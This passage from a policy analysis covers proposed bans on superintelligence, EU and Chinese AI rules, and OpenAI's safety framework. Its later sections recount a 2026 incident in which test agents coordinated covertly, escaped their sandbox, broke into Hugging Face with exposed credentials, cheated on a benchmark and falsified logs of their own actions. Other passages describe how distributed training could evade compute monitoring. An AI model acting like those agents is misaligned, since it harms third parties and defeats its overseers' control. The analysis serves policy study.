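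Even the sixfold rate may be too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the computing needed to match an earlier model's abilities may fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, within 11 months a legal training run would match what now takes 40 times the limit. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

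To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, the council would have to lower the limit by almost 9 percent a month. The head of the treaty's technical staff may change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the online treaty, a majority of the council is enough, while under the November agreement either the United States or China could veto the change. The old limit would then return while training kept getting more efficient, so deadlock would favour whichever country wanted a weaker treaty.

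It couldn't do that for long, because after three years less than one chip would be equivalent to a 16-chip cluster, and inspectors would have to watch individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Their limit on computing therefore depends on their limit on research.

### A cap on training and the agents that already exist

Training compute doesn't measure agency or danger. The treaty would ban a huge model that could only forecast the weather, and would let a company run thousands of copies of an existing agent for weeks without supervision, as long as they did no forbidden training or research. Scher and colleagues accept that compute is only a proxy, but a regulator can check it before a model exists, which is a considerable advantage for a ban that has to work in advance.

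The proxy was more convincing when the paper proposing the treaty was written. The paper judged that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. It also warned that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but if the treaty took effect today, the models behind those agents would remain legal.

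The cap also misses improvements to a finished model from better tools, better instructions or more time to work. These don't count as training because they don't change the model's internal numbers. The technical staff would test new models and watch for such methods, and they could lower the limits in response, but a lower training limit would not affect models that already exist. The November agreement also partly relies on large training runs staying necessary, and Scher and colleagues saw early signs in OpenAI's reasoning models that this might be changing.

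### Finding the chips

The treaty would register chips, whereas the British draft would make suppliers record who their customers are. Each state would have to report the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and move the chips to a declared site if necessary. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their property and continue to run existing models. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and then secretly repair them.

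New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not. China's own growing chip industry is an exception to this concentration.

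Chips already in use are harder to find when fewer of them are in one place. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Sixteen need 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, officials would depend on sales records, informants and sting operations. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,250 clusters of sixteen.

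A state that suspects a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, a method taken from the chemical weapons treaty. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Under the online treaty, a majority of the council could order one, but the November agreement would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

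That is a serious weakness, since these are the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues presumably accepted it because neither country would join a body that could overrule its government. Both would keep their own spies and satellites, and a veto would itself raise suspicion. The agreement also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may reveal more than 20 inspections would, because any secret project large enough to matter would employ many people.

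### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check whether anyone is using them to train a large new model, which is illegal, or only to run an existing one, which is legal. With the methods of 2025, inspectors can tell the difference from outside, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore make large-scale training impractical by connecting groups of chips with slow cables.

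Inspectors could also have the operator declare every job, then rerun a random sample to see whether they got the same results. If 5 percent of the declarations were false, a sample of 60 jobs would miss all of them less than 5 percent of the time, since 0.95^60 is about 0.046. Power meters could reveal jobs that the operator hadn't declared. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

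Most of this would need people on site, because remote monitoring isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand a state cheating in secret. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they expected it to take two to five years from then. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

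Research was still at an early stage in 2026. In June, MIRI published a project on trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a chip that might let it report on its work without exposing the owner's data. In July, it published one on limiting the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, guesses that governments could introduce stopgap measures in about a year, and that developers would need at least another year to get around them unless AI itself sped up the research. If that is right, crude methods could give researchers time to develop better ones.

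The main technical threat to this scheme is distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together over ordinary connections. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to do this with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Slow cables are a weaker barrier if training passes less data between chips, and small clusters are more dangerous if they can work together. Fifty sites with sixteen H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks at 40 percent of top speed, if the connections didn't slow them further.

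Such a network would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips that work on a job together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that fifty small, apparently lawful sites were connected. The November agreement limits memory for this reason, since a site with little memory can hold only a small part of a large model. Concern has grown since then. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the threat to the institute's own proposal.

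### Banning research

The treaty would divide restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. States could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited kind, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Both versions cover better training methods, distributed training and more efficient AI chips, but the online treaty also restricts any improvement in the efficiency of advanced AI and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November agreement covers only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

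The difference would matter to a university lecturer who found a way to train language models with half the computing. Under the online treaty, the discovery would clearly be restricted research, and the technical staff could ban the lecturer from teaching it. Under the November agreement, it would be restricted only if it reduced the computing needed "dramatically", and a lawyer could argue that halving it isn't dramatic. Yet a few such discoveries a year would produce the threefold improvement that the drafters want to stop.

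Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue for it because more efficient training methods would make the limit on training harder to enforce. A single H100 running at top speed would need 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after four years the same chip could train an equally capable model in less than five months. Governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring private computers and giving up the limit.

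They also point out that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching and publishing computer science would affect many more people and would surely reach the Court.

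Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring researchers. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so monitoring the most important people looks feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

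Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that such surveillance threatens self-government by arguing that the present course is worse, because a company that controlled a superintelligence would put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Their argument depends on superintelligence being near. If it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would create a permanent register of scientists without any benefit.

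### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They outline a route that starts with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, followed by exchanges of information about data centres, and only later the limits. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

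The treaty puts pressure on countries that don't join by allowing only members to own large clusters or buy AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud computing could succeed without every country joining. This is plausible if the country that refuses is small and has to import its chips. If China or the United States refused, there would be no such coalition, and the proposal has no substitute for either country.

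If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, Article XII would authorise "protective actions" against both members and non-members. These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The article applies to activities aimed at developing superintelligence, and the treaty presumes that aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without permission. A country that had never signed could therefore face a military strike for training a model about as large as DeepSeek-V3.

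Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a treaty does not bind states that haven't joined it. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far states may act before an attack has begun. The council would decide afterwards whether each action was necessary and proportionate. In the November version, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

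Members could leave on 12 months' notice, but they would first have to disable their large clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. The remaining members could still attack them if they later tried to build superintelligence. The drafters justify these terms by arguing that one departure could start a race. A country with a large AI industry would lose so much by leaving that joining would be close to irreversible, although the council could keep changing the limits the country had agreed to.

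## Bans already in force in the European Union and China

The two bills and the treaty are still proposals. The European Union and China already ban certain AI practices, so companies there have had to work out what the bans cover and change their products to comply. Lawmakers in both places were mainly worried about surveillance, manipulation and unhealthy attachment, rather than machines that escape human control.

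Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the ethics guidelines that regulators mostly issue for AI with the binding rules the EU adopted in 2024. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The original text of *Article 5* covers eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
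- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unfair treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
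- using biometric data to infer things like race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with a few exceptions, such as searches for missing people

For most of these practices, the Act forbids placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it there for the first time. Putting it into service includes a company's first use of its own system, so a company can break the law without selling anything.

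Article 5 does not ban developing a system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A laboratory could therefore train a model to manipulate people as effectively as possible. The authorities could not object under Article 5 until someone supplied or used the model, whereas the British draft could make the training itself a crime.

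### Autonomy without a limit

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", meaning that it can act with some independence from people. This helps to separate AI from ordinary software, but Article 5 doesn't set a level at which autonomy becomes illegal. An agent could run a company for a year without supervision and not break Article 5, unless it also did something on the article's list of prohibited practices. Using a chatbot to manipulate people in a way the article prohibits is illegal even if an employee approves every message.

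Elsewhere, the Act requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps run a power grid, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This protects human sovereignty in its narrowest sense, but it is a design requirement, not a ban. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

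### What counts as manipulation

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the ban on manipulation. An authority has to establish a technique, an effect on someone's decisions and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

The technique may be subliminal, such as showing an image too briefly for anyone to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", such as a chatbot imitating the voice of a user's friend to defraud them. The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so a technique can count even if no one planned the manipulation. A model can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers preferred the manipulative ones.

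The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary persuasion, such as an advertisement that openly appeals to people's feelings, remains legal. The authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the Act covers systems with that "objective" or that "effect". But a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns against assuming such an intention where the distortion comes from factors external to the system.

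Harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the recital includes harm that accumulates over time. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of its examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking stays legal because the Commission doesn't regard the stress users may suffer as significant harm.

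This test is more workable than asking whether a system could overpower a government. Medical records and bank statements can document harm to a person, and an authority may act before harm occurs if it is "reasonably likely". It is harder to show what the person would have decided without the manipulation.

### Enforcement in the EU

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, similar to the bodies that check the safety of toys and electrical goods. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities can order a company to withdraw a system, so they don't have to rely only on fines, which may come too late. They must also report to the Commission every year on any prohibited practices they find.

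Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to an independent online guide to *Chapter II* of the Act. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The fines became available in August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, but people could already go to court before then.

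The law leaves much to judgement. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

### Adding a ban on sexual imagery

In 2026 the EU added two more prohibited practices to Article 5. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify and delay parts of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, contained no such prohibitions. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the national governments, added a ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to its negotiating position in March 2026. At the same time, the European Parliament proposed a ban on intimate imagery made without consent.

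The two institutions adopted the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the new bans start to apply. That is about nine months after the Council proposed them, whereas the original eight bans began to apply almost four years after the Commission proposed them.

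Lawmakers moved this quickly partly because they could attach the bans to a package already under negotiation. The Commission can extend the Act's list of high-risk uses by a faster procedure, but changing Article 5 requires a new law. If a dangerous new kind of agent appeared when no suitable package was under negotiation, banning it would probably take much longer.

The law firm Cooley explains that the new wording of the first ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has freely and explicitly consented. Cuatrecasas adds that editing an existing picture doesn't count as manipulating it if the edit exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity shown. The bans cover systems designed to make such material and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026),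 some that could reasonably be expected to produce it. They could therefore apply to general-purpose image generators.

An inspector can test a nudifier app by uploading a picture and checking the result. The inspector can't tell from the picture whether the person in it consented, so they would also have to check how the app asks for consent. Testing for child abuse material could itself be a crime, though Orrick notes that this ban is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, which could protect people with a legitimate reason to handle such material. Testing whether an app produces forbidden pictures is still far easier than testing whether a system could escape human control.

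### China's rules on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules in April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The rules apply only to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating to offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Customer service bots, workplace assistants and tools for education or research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

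The definition was wider in the December 2025 draft, which referred only to "emotional interaction" (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version partly settles this by adding the word "sustained" and the exemptions.

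The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text of China's interim measures on humanlike AI interaction services into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 prohibits services from encouraging suicide, tricking users into revealing secrets, or psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It also prohibits them from flattering or indulging users so much that the users become emotionally dependent. Under Article 10, companies may not make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of users' social lives a goal of the service. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

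Article 8 also protects the state by prohibiting content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. This defends the government's power to command, but it restricts what citizens can discuss with a machine without helping them govern themselves.

Adults may still have virtual partners, under certain conditions. The company must make clear that the partner is an AI system and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must assess the service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. App stores must check the company's paperwork. The rules also encourage companies to develop companions for elderly people.

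China's fines are far smaller than Europe's, and for a large company they matter far less than having its service closed. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities usually first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the breach is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed.

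### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

The largest companies pulled features before the rules took effect. According to Chen, ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao that its "agent" feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba said it would disable human-like and user-created agents in Qwen on 10 July and Qwen's wider agent functions on 15 July. These "agents" were mostly characters with a fixed personality and tone, rather than AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools. They included tutors and assistants as well as companions, so the companies removed more than the rules required.

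Doubao's notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". According to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty about the new rules, and the timing makes that explanation more plausible. One user who lost an AI boyfriend told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if their parents had forced them apart.

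Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) argues that the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" is unclear and that the rules largely leave companies to interpret it. For example, a writing assistant can become a confidant if its user keeps talking to it about a divorce. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) also want clearer definitions. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly.

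The closures don't prove that the rules reduced emotional dependence. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it owns, and smaller apps kept running. Minors can get around age checks by registering with an adult's identity number. The safety assessment does not score emotional dependence separately, so a company could pass without measuring the main thing the rules are meant to prevent.

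### A companion that discourages its user from leaving

Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion every evening. When she types "goodbye", it replies that it will be lonely, accuses her of abandoning it and asks what it did wrong. She often stays for another two hours. The companion learned these unscripted replies because its developer rewarded it for keeping conversations going.

In Europe, an authority could reasonably argue that the technique is manipulative, since the developer chose the reward that produced it. To show the effect, the authority could order the company to compare two groups of users. If 40 percent of those who heard the pleading stayed, against 15 percent of those who heard a plain goodbye, the pleading probably changed many people's decisions. The comparison would not show that a particular woman would have left, but the Act also covers effects on groups.

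Proving significant harm would be the main obstacle. Losing one evening is not significant harm, but losing sleep for months or becoming seriously depressed might be. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, so the ban can apply to companions. To use Article 5 to stop the companion's pleading, the authority would need evidence that harm this serious was at least reasonably likely.

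The same case would be much easier to prove in China. Article 19 of the rules requires a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword, and forbids it to hinder the user by continuing the conversation. A single transcript could prove a breach, because the authority would not have to show that the woman would otherwise have left or that staying harmed her.

Article 19 is easy to enforce because it is narrow. It would not apply if the companion made the woman feel guilty about planning a weekend with friends, because she would not have asked to leave. The authority would have to rely on the ban on inducing dependence, and it is unclear whether that ban also requires proof of damage to her real relationships. In City-Yuwa's translation, dependence and damage are parts of one prohibition, while Just Security treats them as alternatives.

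Neither law would ask how autonomous the companion was. It could break both without using a single tool or making a plan.

### How other countries treat loss of control

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. It excludes the United States, China and all defence rules. The researchers wanted to know whether national law could supply the material for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that it largely could not.

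Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern harmful results. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a level of capability at which it takes effect, so even where a government has banned a dangerous ability, developers can't look up the level at which the ban applies.

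Few of the bans address the gravest dangers. The survey found only one prohibition on AI that helps people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking. Loss of control has more, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates. Schwab and colleagues found four ways of wording the restriction:

- Ethics documents in the Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
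- The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework for government agencies that includes limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only the companies that sign it, commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

If an agent copied itself to another server without permission, the outcome would differ under each of these texts. In New South Wales, the copying would probably breach the limits if a government agency ran the agent. In India, the outcome would depend on whether copying counted as a critical action, and in the Emirates on whether the agent had hurt or deceived anyone. Under the EU code, the question would be whether the developer should have gone ahead with the model.

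The prohibitions are also weak on detection. Some 56 percent don't specify how anyone would discover a breach, and more than half of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans include a means of detection less often than conditional ones, and 27 of the 39 include none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans mostly appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputations, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

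The numbers are rough because the study is a working draft and covers selected jurisdictions rather than a random sample. It also generally counts each section of a document as one record, so a high count doesn't mean a strong law. But the pattern fits the EU's recent additions. Governments have banned the most where they could extend existing criminal or online safety law, as with child sexual abuse material. Domestic law has nothing comparable to extend to loss of control, so legislators would have to devise the threshold, the test and the penalty themselves.

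## OpenAI's own danger threshold and the 2026 agent breaches

OpenAI defined a dangerous level of hacking ability, and promised how it would respond, well before any of its models could reach that level. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached it, and it released the model two days later.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They concern biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. Each has a High threshold and a more serious one called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model with suitable tools is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

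- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" (well-defended) critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

An evaluator can at least try to test for both conditions, as with the four skills in the British draft. Both also require some agency, because the model has to work without step-by-step direction. But OpenAI sets no threshold for agency alone. It treats a model's ability to act alone for long periods, and its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which don't oblige it to stop.

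If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It can still sell a Critical model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and judged the result.

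### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it ran as an agent. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, which is a sensible rule when a danger is hard to prove. The emergency direction in the British draft works similarly.

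OpenAI then made the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few. A company can rule against its own product on such evidence, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a few systems count as "many".

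OpenAI halted only part of its development. It paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but gave the breach of Hugging Face as the reason. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, so the most important pause was over before the public learned that a model had crossed the threshold. The same announcement described what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. The framework arguably permits this order of events, since it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so.

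OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with access for more defenders to follow. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The company also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security.

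On 29 September, less than a month after Astra became its first model designated Critical, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The appendix describes "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Crossing the Critical threshold had changed who could use Astra for hacking and how closely OpenAI monitored it, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

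### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A company can also withdraw its promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 pledge as one the company should keep.

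A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. But Anthropic's new policy allows it to continue when the competition is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it announces this, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and still protects the public better than the rival does. A law would weaken the argument for continuing by binding every company in the country at once, though it would not bind companies abroad.

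### The breach of Hugging Face

Astra took no part in the July breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the agents responsible ran on an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and to work in groups, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to get a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

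According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages in an internal software service, and others found them and replied. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among those 198. The agents exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that other people had exposed. They used these to break into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

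OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work.

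The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was probably outside their task but carried on. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

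OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one we get.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with the help of its own AI monitoring. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Its security team had already cut off network access for the attackers, whose last recorded action was on 13 July (noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026)).

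The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

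Sanders's office says that OpenAI took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. Whether that is right depends on which event starts the count:

| Event | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet without permission (26 May) | 55 |
| Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the service (8 July) | 12 |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | 9 |

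The claim is fair for the July escape onto the internet but too high for the break-in at Hugging Face. It also implies that the problem was slow detection, but OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it much earlier. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service and shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

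Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. This would also have weakened a law that relied on companies to report dangerous behaviour, because OpenAI could not have reported what its leaders didn't understand.

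### Trying the definitions on the July agents

The July agents are a good test of the definitions in the bills and proposals because the agents have already demonstrated their abilities. The table assumes that each rule was already in force where OpenAI worked when it began training the research model.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British definition of superintelligence | No, even after the breach | The agents overpowered none of the four authorities |
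| British hacking skill | Yes, before it | Test results and the June takeover of an internal service |
| American test of human performance | Not on this evidence | The breach shows ability in only one domain |
| American test of disempowering humanity | No, even after the breach | Breaking into companies falls far short of this |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Probably, before it | The purpose and method of the training |
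| Treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP | Almost certainly, before it | Chip and training records |

A British prosecutor might argue that agents able to take over a company's servers could also disable a police network, but the breach doesn't show how well that network is defended. The agents' hacking skill would be much easier to prove, though only work to improve it is an offence. OpenAI has said that it trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, "among other capabilities", so it might deny that it intended to improve hacking. A recklessness charge would be more promising, because the draft presumes substantial risk. The Home Secretary could also have stopped the tests in June with an emergency direction, if anyone had told the Home Office what was happening.

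The American performance test would have a court compare a "system" with people, but the bill's definition doesn't settle whether a system is a single agent or all 700 together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone, so the group might beat people in domains where each agent would lose.

The bill's list of precursors fits the agents better, since it includes the capacity to deceive humans. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Investigators found this evidence only after the breach. When OpenAI later reviewed earlier training, it also found that complex cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. An inspector with the same monitoring tools might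 have noticed this before the breach.

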